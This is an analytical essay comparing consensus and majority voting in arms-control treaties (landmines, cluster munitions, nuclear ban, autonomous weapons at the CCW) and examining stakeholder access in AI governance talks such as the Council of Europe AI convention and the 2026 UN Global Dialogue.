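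Governments wrote one landmine treaty by consensus and another under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote, all within a year and a half, so the two make a good comparison. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty to which states add a protocol for each type of weapon, and its members work by consensus. In May 1996 they tightened its landmine protocol but still allowed anti-personnel mines that were detectable and either destroyed themselves or lay in marked and guarded areas. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan all joined this protocol. In September 1997 a separate conference, whose rules allowed a two-thirds vote, adopted a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, and none of the five has joined it.

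### Why a veto matters when nobody has to join

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, but it can still put pressure on the others. It can make a weapon disreputable, change what those states' allies will buy or allow on their territory, and give critics an agreed text to quote. An objecting state can prevent this pressure from building by blocking the treaty's adoption instead of just staying out.

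Governments that favour consensus can reasonably reply that a treaty without the main military powers regulates the wrong countries. The 1996 protocol supports this argument because it put at least some limits on the largest armies.

Negotiators can also try for consensus and vote if it fails. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, at a UN conference that required consensus. Five days later its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020, while the United States voted in favour but has not ratified it.

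Taking a blocked treaty to the General Assembly does not get around every veto. India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in Geneva in August 1996, and the General Assembly adopted it the next month. But India is one of the states that must ratify the treaty before it can enter into force, so India kept its veto.

When the objectors won't change their position, the majority can accept a weaker text, wait, take the talks elsewhere, or combine these options. In 1996 many governments accepted the CCW's weaker landmine protocol and, a few months later, began work on a ban outside the CCW.

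### The landmine ban

Canada invited interested governments to Ottawa in October 1996. Its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised most of them at the end by asking them to come back and sign a ban before the end of 1997. The process then moved quickly:

1. Austria circulated a draft treaty in the autumn of 1996. Officials from 111 states discussed it in Vienna in February 1997, and Austria had produced a third version by May.
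2. In Brussels in June, 97 states endorsed the aim of a ban and sent the Austrian draft to a conference in Oslo.
3. Delegates in Oslo negotiated for less than three weeks and adopted the treaty on 18 September.
4. In Ottawa that December, 122 states signed it.

At Oslo, the United States demanded an exception for Korea, permission to keep anti-personnel mines that protect anti-tank mines, and a long delay before the main duties applied. Under consensus, the other countries would have had to accept some of these demands or give up on the treaty. Since they could vote, they refused, and the United States withdrew its proposals and did not sign.

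The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, also wrote a treaty text, but delegates in Oslo amended the Austrian draft instead. The campaign attended as an observer, with the right to speak but not to vote, and its comments on the Austrian draft probably had more effect than its own text. The 1996 protocol covered mines "primarily designed" to be set off by a person, which left room to argue that a mine with two purposes wasn't covered. The campaign and the ICRC objected to "primarily", and the 1997 definition omits it.

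### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition scatters many small bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill people years later. In November 2006 the CCW's members could not agree to negotiate a ban, and Norway announced that it would start separate talks.

In Oslo in February 2007, 46 states committed to finishing a treaty on cluster munitions by the end of 2008. Norway, Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru led the process and wrote the text that delegates amended. Governments that wanted to participate fully in the final conference had to first endorse a declaration of its aims, which kept out states that might have come only to obstruct. In Dublin, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions on 30 May 2008.

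The text contained compromises even though the strongest opponents had stayed away. Article 21 lets members take part in military operations with states that use cluster munitions. Campaigners disliked it, but American allies would probably have refused to join without it.

The CCW continued to discuss cluster munitions, and in 2011 the United States and others supported a weaker protocol there that would have banned only older ones. This time about fifty states, most of them members of the new treaty, used the consensus rule to block the protocol because they thought it would legitimise the weapon. States that move talks to another forum therefore remain members of the original one and can still veto agreements there.

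### What the two treaties achieved

Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the number of countries producing mines has fallen from more than fifty to roughly a dozen. Members of the cluster munitions treaty have destroyed all the stocks they declared, which contained about 179 million small bombs. The destruction of stocks is the best evidence that the treaties changed what governments did, because governments could otherwise have put it off. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013, though clearance programmes and the end of some wars also contributed a lot to that fall. Casualties later rose again, to more than 6,000 in 2024, mostly because of wars in countries such as Syria, Myanmar and Ukraine.

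Both treaties seem to have affected some countries and companies outside them. The United States largely stopped using anti-personnel mines, and Textron, then the last American maker of cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would stop producing them. That restraint weakened in wartime, when the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024, even though Ukraine belonged to the Mine Ban Treaty.

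Members have also begun to leave. Lithuania withdrew from the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, which never joined and has laid mines on a large scale in Ukraine. Ukraine could not do the same, because a withdrawal doesn't take effect while the departing state is in an armed conflict. Instead, it announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. The treaty has no clause on suspension, and several members objected.

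About 160 states remain in the Mine Ban Treaty, including Norway, which also borders Russia but did not withdraw with the others in 2025. But the withdrawals suggest that when a dangerous neighbour has not joined a ban, members stay in it only as long as they think they can do without the weapon.

*Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Fruet, 2026) lists a meeting on cluster munitions in Laos among the major disarmament talks of autumn 2026. Regular meetings let members question each other about compliance, though non-members can ignore them.

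### The Model Nuclear Weapons Convention and the 2017 ban

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, a forum for nuclear disarmament talks, has also been blocked. It has 65 members, works by consensus, and has not produced a treaty since its test ban talks ended in 1996. The Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, which Costa Rica had circulated at the UN since 1997, did not overcome the nuclear powers' opposition to negotiating.

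The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, founded in 2007, at first promoted the model. The campaign later turned to a shorter treaty banning nuclear weapons, which other states could adopt without the nuclear powers. In December 2016 the General Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to hold a conference on such a ban. Delegates adopted the treaty in July 2017 by 122 votes to 1, with the Netherlands voting against and Singapore abstaining.

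| | Model convention, 2007 version | Treaty adopted in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | To ban nuclear weapons and dismantle them in stages | To ban nuclear weapons, leaving most details of dismantling until an armed state joins |
| Timetable | Five phases over about fifteen years | None in the text; in 2022 members set a limit of ten years |
| Inspection | A new international agency | Existing inspections, plus an authority that members would choose later |
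| Role of nuclear-armed states | They carry out the central duties | The treaty can work as a ban without them |

The adopted treaty is easier to bring into force but does less about existing weapons. It needed only fifty ratifications and entered into force in January 2021. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, and no arsenal is known to have shrunk because of it. The treaty may still affect what banks finance and which governments agree to host weapons, but so far it is mostly a commitment by states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them.

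This is a fairly good example of both the strength and weakness of moving talks. The majority got a legally binding ban after two decades of deadlock, but to get it, supporters gave up most of the model treaty's procedures for dismantling warheads, which had taken years to design.

### Ten years of talks on autonomous weapons

The same problem now affects autonomous weapons, a technology that depends on AI. These weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. The CCW's members set up a group of governmental experts on them at their Fifth Review Conference in 2016, according to the *Final report* (2025) of the Meeting of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW.

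In 2023 they asked the group to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) describes the sessions that followed. The Dutch chair presented a rolling text and revised it from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the text was good enough to start negotiations, and by September 2026 more than 70 states had taken that position.

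Meanwhile, the full membership did very little. Its annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, and delegates skipped the general debate.

The expert group agreed on its elements on 4 September 2026. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based largely on conference documents, summarises them. States should keep autonomous weapons under responsible human command, limit the types of target and the time and area of an operation, and be able to switch the weapons off where feasible. They should guard against biased data and operators who trust the machine too much, and they cannot transfer responsibility to a machine.

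These rules are sensible but mostly restate the existing laws of war. The ICRC complained that the group had not agreed on any prohibitions. In particular, it wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behaviour users cannot predict.

Supporters of a treaty then prepared for the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November. At a New York forum on 23 September, Austria's foreign minister called on the conference to begin negotiations and offered to work with any state willing to do so (Future of Life Institute, *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*, 2026). In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a negotiating mandate. The mandate contained no specific prohibitions (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). Delegates would have negotiated those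 from the September elements.

Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the relevant committee, offered a slower timetable, while the United States proposed a different kind of document. 日本時事新聞 compares their plans with the outcome:

| | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
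| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument whose legal nature is still open | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

On 29 October, the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to move to negotiations (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China abstained.

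### What the United States and Russia objected to

The American case was mainly about legal form. In a working paper of 4 November, which 日本時事新聞 summarises, the United States argued that governments could revise a non-binding document as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal restrictions.

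A treaty can take years to enter into force, so the point about speed is fair. But a state can follow the treaty's rules voluntarily before then, and the American timetable for a first version was the slowest of the three. The more serious disagreement was over whether governments should be free to change their minds later.

Russia also argued that no new law was needed because existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Jurist also cites an earlier paper in which Russia argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests and stay within the consensus framework. On the conference's opening day, the Russian state broadcaster RT (2026) reported that Moscow considered additional restrictions and bans premature. A month earlier, the Russian news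 site Infox (2026) had reported that Moscow refused to support "radical" states that wanted an "instant ban".

That last description doesn't fit the seven states' proposal, which would have started a year of negotiations without deciding on a ban in advance. The claim about existing law is stronger, since commanders already have to distinguish soldiers from civilians, whatever weapon they use. Most governments at the conference replied that those laws were not written for targeting decisions by machines, and the September text did not settle how a commander could meet that duty with a weapon whose behavior nobody can predict.

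### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) had reported that the United States and Russia looked set to oppose binding talks. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) links the disruption to a dispute over observers' rights. Delegates never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

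Campaigners' estimates of support varied with what they counted, but supporters far outnumbered opponents in both of the estimates below. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports the campaign Stop Killer Robots' figures of 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against. Halfway through the week, the same campaign's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98, including states merely open to negotiating one.

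The fullest account of the final hours is by Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold writes from the pro-treaty side, as part of the advocacy group Lex International, but the sequence of wording is specific:

| When | Task proposed for the expert group |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "negotiate" and "protocol" now among several bracketed options |
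| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly refused the word "negotiate" to the end, and delegates said its head of delegation had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The loss of the word "protocol" probably matters more, though much of the commentary focused on "negotiate". The verb that replaced "negotiate", "elaborate", is also used in the mandate for a treaty on crimes against humanity. But the majority had already given up "protocol" by two in the morning, which left no assurance that the result would be binding.

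Under the adopted decision, the expert group must write an instrument "by consensus" without prejudging its nature. The instrument will set out which principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to these weapons and how to implement them. The group must also consider whether states need to codify or develop that law. It will report to the CCW's members in 2028 and recommend a legal form for the text, including whether to adopt it as a binding protocol. Its next session is from 1 to 5 March 2027.

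ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but admitted that it might fall short. Secretary-General Guterres had wanted negotiations on binding rules to begin by the end of the year. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

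The group can now write the instrument itself instead of a list of elements for one, which is some progress. But it has only twenty meeting days over two years, fewer than the seven states wanted in 2027 alone. It must also adopt its report by consensus, so the United States or Russia can block a recommendation for a protocol in 2028. Kommersant (2026), a Russian newspaper, describes the outcome as a postponement of the question until then, which seems right, though the majority also accepted a weaker text.

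### Whether the autonomous weapons talks should move

Løvold concludes that states serious about these weapons will now have to act elsewhere. Conditions for this are fairly good because seven governments from several regions have already sponsored a mandate, and the elements could serve as a starting text. The General Assembly can also set up a conference by majority vote, as it did on nuclear weapons.

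The vote of 163 to 5 is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the resolution asked the CCW to negotiate, and the 42 countries that endorsed the rolling text in 2025 also referred to negotiations within the CCW. Some of them might not support a treaty that the main military powers had rejected.

日本時事新聞 raises a second objection from Japan's point of view. If China, Russia, North Korea and the United States stayed out of a protocol, it would restrict Japan but not those neighbours or its main ally. The departures from the Mine Ban Treaty show that governments act on this kind of fear.

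Still, the case for moving to a separate treaty seems stronger than the case for waiting. The United States opposes binding rules whatever their content, and Russia would not even accept the word "negotiate". Unless one of those positions changes, more discussion and better drafting won't produce a protocol in 2028. A separate treaty could at least stop its members from fielding weapons whose behavior they cannot predict, which would benefit their own soldiers and civilians regardless of what Russia did.

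The supporters could also use the two years they have to prepare a complete draft outside the CCW, offer it to the expert group, and decide in advance to take it to the General Assembly if the group rejects a protocol in 2028. That would give the objectors a reason to bargain, which the present mandate does not.

### What a treaty on frontier AI could gain by moving

Governments have not yet begun treaty talks on frontier AI, so their first decision is which decision-making rule to use. The weapons treaties are a good argument against relying on consensus alone in any large forum. A mandate could require delegates to seek consensus until a fixed date and then allow a two-thirds vote. The same rule could apply to adopting the agenda.

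Voting cannot solve the central problem with a limit on training, which is that no majority can bind the United States and China, and they have most of the computing power. If the two negotiated alone, any treaty would need both of them, so consensus would be the only possible rule. Moving wider talks to a forum that votes would remove their veto over the text, but they could still stay out of the treaty and go on training.

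Suppose a coalition without either power has 10 per cent of the world's frontier computing, and its treaty stops 90 per cent of the dangerous training runs there. If such runs are again proportional to computing power, the treaty directly prevents 9 per cent of the world total. To prevent as many again, the norm would have to persuade developers outside the coalition to give up one dangerous run in ten.

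It is very uncertain whether outsiders would change their behaviour in response to an AI treaty. Outsiders to earlier weapons treaties changed their behaviour most on landmines and cluster munitions, which major armies could largely do without in peacetime. They changed it least on nuclear weapons, which they regard as essential. Governments and companies that see frontier AI as a source of military and economic power seem likely to treat it more like nuclear weapons. Stigma also works better when the harm is visible. Photographs of people injured by mines helped build support for the ban, but an AI training run looks like any other activity in a data centre.

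A coalition that required testing for access to its markets would have some influence that the mine campaigners lacked. A developer in California could find it easier to follow the coalition's testing rules everywhere than to keep two sets of procedures. Developers would be less likely to follow a ban on training everywhere, because they would have to give up the model altogether.

The argument for moving talks to another forum depends on the subject. Rules on testing, incident reporting and whistleblower protection are useful even if only twenty states adopt them, so it would be a mistake to let one objector delay them for a decade. A limit on AI training should be negotiated wherever the United States and China are both willing to negotiate, even if that gives each of them a veto.

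Drafters could put testing and reporting rules and a training limit in one treaty, with separate conditions for entry into force. The articles on testing and reporting might take effect once any twenty states had ratified the treaty, and the training limit only once both the United States and China had joined. Other states would then not have to restrain their own developers while the two largest competitors remained free of the limit. Either power could delay the limit indefinitely by not joining, but it could not stop the other articles from taking effect.

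## What stakeholder engagement involves

Many people without a vote will want to shape an AI treaty, including outside drafters, AI companies, scientists and campaigners. Diplomats call their involvement "stakeholder engagement", a phrase that covers two activities. In the first, drafters try to win governments' support for their text, mostly in private. In the second, non-state bodies take part in official talks under rules that states set.

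### Winning over governments

Authors who want a government to propose their clause have to find the officials who decide that government's position. Nearly every UN member has a permanent mission in New York, and most have one in Geneva. Diplomats there know which delegations are sympathetic and how long a text will stay open to changes. But in a small mission one person may cover AI along with a dozen other subjects, and diplomats usually negotiate on instructions from their capital. Before writing instructions on AI, a foreign ministry would probably consult the technology, trade and defence ministries, and any of them could stop a proposal that the mission liked.

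Regional groups often agree on a common position before talks open, so an author who first approaches the African Group or the EU's delegates on the opening day may be too late. An author also needs to convince government legal advisers, who check whether a new duty is compatible with the constitution and with treaties the country has already joined. Many travel to New York each October for the General Assembly's Sixth Committee debates, where an author can meet dozens in a week.

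Most stakeholder engagement does not require conference accreditation. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, a guide for civil society, advises groups to share their analysis with national delegations, because governments take part in the UN's AI talks through their missions. The main drawback is secrecy. When a government proposes wording that a company or campaign wrote, other delegations may never learn who wrote it unless that government credits the source, as Brazil, Ecuador and Paraguay credited the World Blind Union.

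Attending negotiations and influencing the treaty text are separate activities, and an organisation can do well at one and badly at the other. It might attend every open session of a conference without changing a word of the text, while an author who attends none might get a whole article formally proposed through one sympathetic ministry.

### Governments as stakeholders

Governments are stakeholders too, although UN documents often refer to "governments and stakeholders" as if the two were separate. A limit on AI training would affect even a country with no AI developers, because it would help determine which models its hospitals could use and whether its companies could ever build their own. Its government would decide whether to join the treaty and would then have to live with the result, so consulting charities and companies does not make up for the absence of governments.

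Small and poor governments need money, time and expertise to take part. For the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, financial support depends on voluntary contributions. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the Dialogue, only "encourages" states, companies and foundations to pay for travel from developing countries, and calls for their contributions to be made public. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Dialogue lists four contributors to the first session: the ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations and the Slovak foreign ministry. One of the German foundations, Heinrich Böll, paid for experts from civil society, not government officials, and covered up to three nights in Geneva, according to CADE's *Heinrich Böll Foundation launches fellowship for Global South voices in AI governance*.

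Doing this properly would cost little. A fund that sent two officials from each of 100 countries to three two-week negotiating sessions a year, at $6,000 a trip, would spend $3.6 million annually, roughly the price of 115 H100 chips in 2025. Compulsory contributions from states would be safer than donations, since donors can choose whom to help and the resolution allows AI companies to donate.

Small delegations cannot attend every meeting when several run at once. If three drafting groups meet at the same time for six hours a day over ten days, they hold 180 hours of negotiation. A delegation of two can attend at most 120 of those hours, and doing so leaves nobody free during the meetings to consult the capital or read the next draft. Limiting the number of parallel meetings would help small delegations more than a formal right to speak in all of them.

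Outside lawyers can supply some of the expertise. Small island states have relied on legal advisers from a London charity, the Foundation for International Environmental Law and Development, since the early climate talks. In 1994 Trinidad and Tobago submitted a draft protocol on the islands' behalf, three years before governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol. A lawyer who joins a delegation this way works for the state, which still needs an official who can judge the advice.

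The Global Network Initiative, an alliance that includes technology companies and human rights groups, held a meeting in Geneva the day after the first Dialogue. Its *Report on Designing AI Governance* (2026) records a suggestion for a "model law" that countries without expert drafters could adapt. Such a law would help a government carry out an AI treaty but would do less to help it negotiate one.

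### Levels of access

For non-state bodies, "participation" can mean anything from sending an email to writing articles alongside diplomats.

| Level | What the body may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Written comment | Send its views before or between meetings | 1,532 submissions to the first Global Dialogue |
| Attendance | Watch and listen | Refused to observers in the Council of Europe's drafting group on AI |
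| Speaking | Address delegates | The landmine campaign in Oslo in 1997 |
| Proposing text | Submit wording for delegates to consider | Allowed to observers in the Council of Europe's full committee on AI |
| A seat in the drafting group | Help write the text | The Disability Convention's working group in 2004 |

States keep the final decision at every level. Attendance is probably more useful than its low place in the table suggests. Unlike a group that sent its comments six months earlier, someone who hears a delegation object to a clause in the morning can offer that delegation different wording at lunch.

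### Accreditation and the power to object

Non-governmental organisations normally take part in the UN's work through "consultative status" with the Economic and Social Council, under Article 71 of the UN Charter. A committee of nineteen states examines the applications. Any member can delay an application by asking further questions, since the committee normally waits for the answers. The International Dalit Solidarity Network, which campaigns against caste discrimination, applied in 2007. India repeatedly questioned the organisation, which received consultative status only in December 2022, when the full Council voted to overrule the committee.

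States negotiating a treaty often admit outside organisations on a "non-objection" basis. The secretariat circulates a list of applicants and admits those to which no state objects. In 2022 Russia used this power to keep more than two dozen organisations out of UN talks on cyber security, and Ukraine used it against several Russian ones. Governments can therefore exclude their most knowledgeable critics without having to answer their criticisms. A mandate for AI talks could limit this by requiring the objecting state to give written reasons and letting the full meeting vote on the objection.

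These rules restrict companies less than they restrict charities. A company can attend through a trade association such as the International Chamber of Commerce, which has been an observer at the General Assembly since 2016. It can also place an employee on a national delegation, since other states have no say in who is on it.

An accredited organisation may still be unable to attend. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions asked the UN to help people from the Global South get visas for the next Dialogue, and to confirm speakers and panel changes at least two weeks ahead.

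### The Council of Europe's closed drafting group

Preparation for the Council of Europe's AI convention was fairly open. From 2019 to 2021 a first committee worked with civil society, academics and industry on a feasibility study and a list of possible elements for a treaty. A new Committee on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, then handled the negotiations.

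According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023), the committee decided in September 2022 to give the drafting to a group limited to potential parties to the treaty. The group was open to the United States, Canada and other non-member governments, but not to civil society observers, who kept their places in the full committee. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American advocacy group that was itself an observer, objected to this difference in treatment in *The CoE Convention on AI, Human Rights, Democracy*.

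Accounts of the reason differ. Statewatch's *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence* notes that the news site Euractiv reported the American request to keep countries' positions private. Euractiv's anonymous sources also said that no formal decision had been taken, and that the secretariat wrote the American proposal into the minutes as if one had been. The official record contradicts the second claim and does not mention an American request. According to the record, Schneider explained that consulting stakeholders did not mean opening every step to them, and that the arrangement respected "long-established practices of intergovernmental cooperation". The two explanations are compatible. Whatever happened in September, the committee formally upheld the arrangement in January 2023.

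It did so after six observers had protested, among them AlgorithmWatch, Fair Trials and the Istanbul Bar Association. They asked for seats in the drafting group or, failing that, permission to watch in silence. Four member states supported closer observation. The committee refused but endorsed a procedure that Schneider proposed:

1. The full committee meets before each drafting session, and observers can propose wording there.
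2. The drafting group meets without them.
3. Within a few days, everyone in the full committee receives the new text and the reasons for the changes.
4. Observers can comment and propose wording again, up to and during the next full meeting.

The same January meeting admitted four more organisations as observers. It also chose a revised draft as the basis for later talks, although the drafters had finished it only the week before, leaving delegations little time to study it.

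Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023) argued that closed drafting conflicted with the committee's own terms of reference. That criticism may be too harsh, since observers could submit text, which they often cannot do in UN talks. But they could not see which government had removed their wording, so they did not know whom to persuade. They could have learned this by attending the drafting sessions, even without the right to speak.

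There is also a respectable case for negotiating in private. In 2004 the political scientist David Stasavage used a formal model to argue that negotiators who bargain in public have reason to take uncompromising positions to show their own side that they are loyal. A better compromise for AI talks might be to keep the sessions private but publish each version of the draft, naming the government that proposed each amendment. The United States would presumably have opposed that in Strasbourg, if Euractiv was right about its motive.

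### Private companies in the final text

Civil society's main substantive concern was whether the convention would cover companies. In ECNL's July 2023 statement, *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards*, campaigners asked for a broad scope and no blanket exemptions for national security or defence. CAIDP later joined AlgorithmWatch and more than 90 other organisations and academics in an open letter demanding equal treatment of the public and private sectors.

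The United States wanted the treaty's duties to apply only to public bodies. The law firm Akin Gump's briefing *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reports that this deadlocked the January 2024 meeting, and that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign. The United States, Canada and Japan had no vote, but CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* observes that the treaty would have been weaker without their signatures.

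The negotiators settled on two levels of duty in Article 3. The convention's rules apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, but it can choose how, as Norway and Ukraine did. The article also exempts activities that protect national security and excludes national defence entirely.

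The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the text "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty, but Concerns Remain*. The organisation's Secretary General was more positive, crediting the result to an "open and inclusive approach" in a statement carried by Irish Tech News. That phrase describes the preparatory years fairly but is much less accurate for the drafting group.

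There is little evidence that closed drafting caused the weak clause on companies. The stalemate arose in the full committee, which observers could attend, and they had been campaigning on the point for at least six months. The observers failed to strengthen the clause because five governments could refuse to sign. Open drafting might have embarrassed those governments earlier, but there is little sign that it would have changed their position.

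The concession secured signatures but no ratifications so far. All five governments had signed by October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. By Natorski's count, eleven states from outside the Council of Europe took part in the drafting, and five of them have signed: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. The convention needs four more ratifications to enter into force.

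### The UN Global Dialogue of July 2026

The first annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was far more open than the Strasbourg drafting group but had much less to decide. The United Nations says the Dialogue "is not a negotiating forum", and the resolution limits it to non-military AI and to two days a year.

All UN members could attend the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and companies, academics and civil society could register. Governments and people from outside government shared the job of chairing the four thematic discussions, which covered AI's opportunities, unequal access, safety and human rights. Aneja and Gupta of the research group Digital Futures Lab report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other stakeholder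 group.

Published attendance figures differ a good deal:

| Source | People | Countries | Organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-chair Rein Tammsaar, speaking on 8 July | 2,200 | Over 100 | 1,800 "entities" |
| UN's own account, autumn 2026 | Over 3,000 | 163 | Over 1,000 |
| EU's diplomatic service | Over 4,200 | More than 170 | Not given |
| Blog of the *European Journal of International Law* | Over 4,200 | Nearly 170 | Not given |

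Tammsaar, Estonia's ambassador to the UN, spoke the day after the meeting, so his figures were probably provisional. EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026) and EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) refer loosely to representatives or participants from a number of countries, which could include people whose governments sent no delegation. Neither explains the figure of 4,200, which might be a count of registrations. EJIL: Talk! links to the UN's page, which now gives a lower total, so the UN may have revised it. The UN's figure of 163 is the best for judging how many governments took part, because it counts countries that sent delegations. It means that at least thirty of the 193 UN members sent none. Global Network Initiative reports that Tammsaar acknowledged criticism that the organisers could not accommodate every member state.

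The two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). Their areas of "emerging convergence" were AI's promise, unequal access to AI, the protection of human rights, especially children's, and the need for international cooperation, with the UN providing a place to meet. These were the co-chairs' own observations and governments did not negotiate them, which Global Partners Digital thinks reduces their political weight.

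The five civil society coalitions had asked the co-chairs for much more, including a call for prohibitions or moratoria on AI uses that pose unacceptable risks to human rights. The four areas of convergence contain no prohibition. They do emphasize human rights and children, as the coalitions wanted, but the EU and other governments had asked for similar things, so it is hard to tell who persuaded the co-chairs.

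Participants also complained about the format. The coalitions found that women and Indigenous peoples had too little representation, and that governments and other participants had few chances to talk directly to each other. At the Geneva meeting on 8 July, some organisations described the earlier consultations as "more monologue than dialogue". Aneja and Gupta's more basic objection is that the UN has no authority to turn the discussion into enforceable commitments. They also criticise the absence of the United States and the lack of attention to what frontier AI companies were doing.

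Governments disagreed about what they were there to discuss. EJIL: Talk! notes that the statement by the G77 and China never mentioned human rights, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay treated them as central. In its view, access to AI technology is the theme most likely to produce commitments.

The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, will come closer to bargaining. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold "intergovernmental consultations" to agree on common understandings of priorities. Under the resolution, they should take stakeholders' contributions into account, but the consultations are between governments. Stakeholders could be excluded once governments start negotiating the wording, as observers were in Strasbourg. Organisations that want to influence the result would do well to approach missions before May.

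### What opening international bodies has changed

*The Opening Up of International Organizations* (2013), by Jonas Tallberg and three colleagues, studied the rules on access at 298 bodies within 50 organisations from 1950 to 2010 and found that access for outsiders had widened greatly, especially after the Cold War. The main reason seemed to be that organisations needed expertise or services that outsiders could provide. Organisations opened up less where governments felt their sovereignty was at stake, as in security.

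That fits the AI talks quite well. Governments in Strasbourg welcomed outsiders while working out what a treaty might contain, but excluded them from the bargaining. It also suggests that a negotiation over limits on frontier AI would be among the hardest to open to outsiders, because it touches on military power.

In 2015, Hans Agné, Lisa Dellmuth and Tallberg surveyed organisations with different degrees of involvement in international bodies and found that those more closely involved did not regard the bodies as more democratic. The result does not support many advocates' expectation that openness makes such bodies more legitimate. Closer involvement may simply expose organisations to more of a body's flaws, and the survey did not cover the general public. Still, the finding is a reason to be sceptical when a forum presents the number of organisations attending as proof of its legitimacy.

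The better argument for giving stakeholders access to negotiations is practical, as the disability talks showed. Engineers who have run large computing clusters could tell negotiators whether a proposed inspection would catch anything, though many of them work for the companies a treaty would regulate.

### AI companies and the tobacco comparison

AI companies already have plenty of access to governments. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, briefed the Security Council at its first meeting on AI in 2023, and Natorski lists Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI among the partners of the G7's process on advanced AI. Negotiators need some of what these companies know, such as how a training run appears in a data centre's records and how an operator might disguise it.

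Companies can benefit from strict rules as well as weak ones. Suppose one company has already trained a model with 10^26 FLOP and its rivals have reached only 10^25. A treaty that banned new training runs above 10^25 FLOP but let owners keep existing models would protect the leader from competition. The company could sincerely support that limit on safety grounds, but negotiators would still need to ask who gains from the exact threshold and the exemption for existing models.

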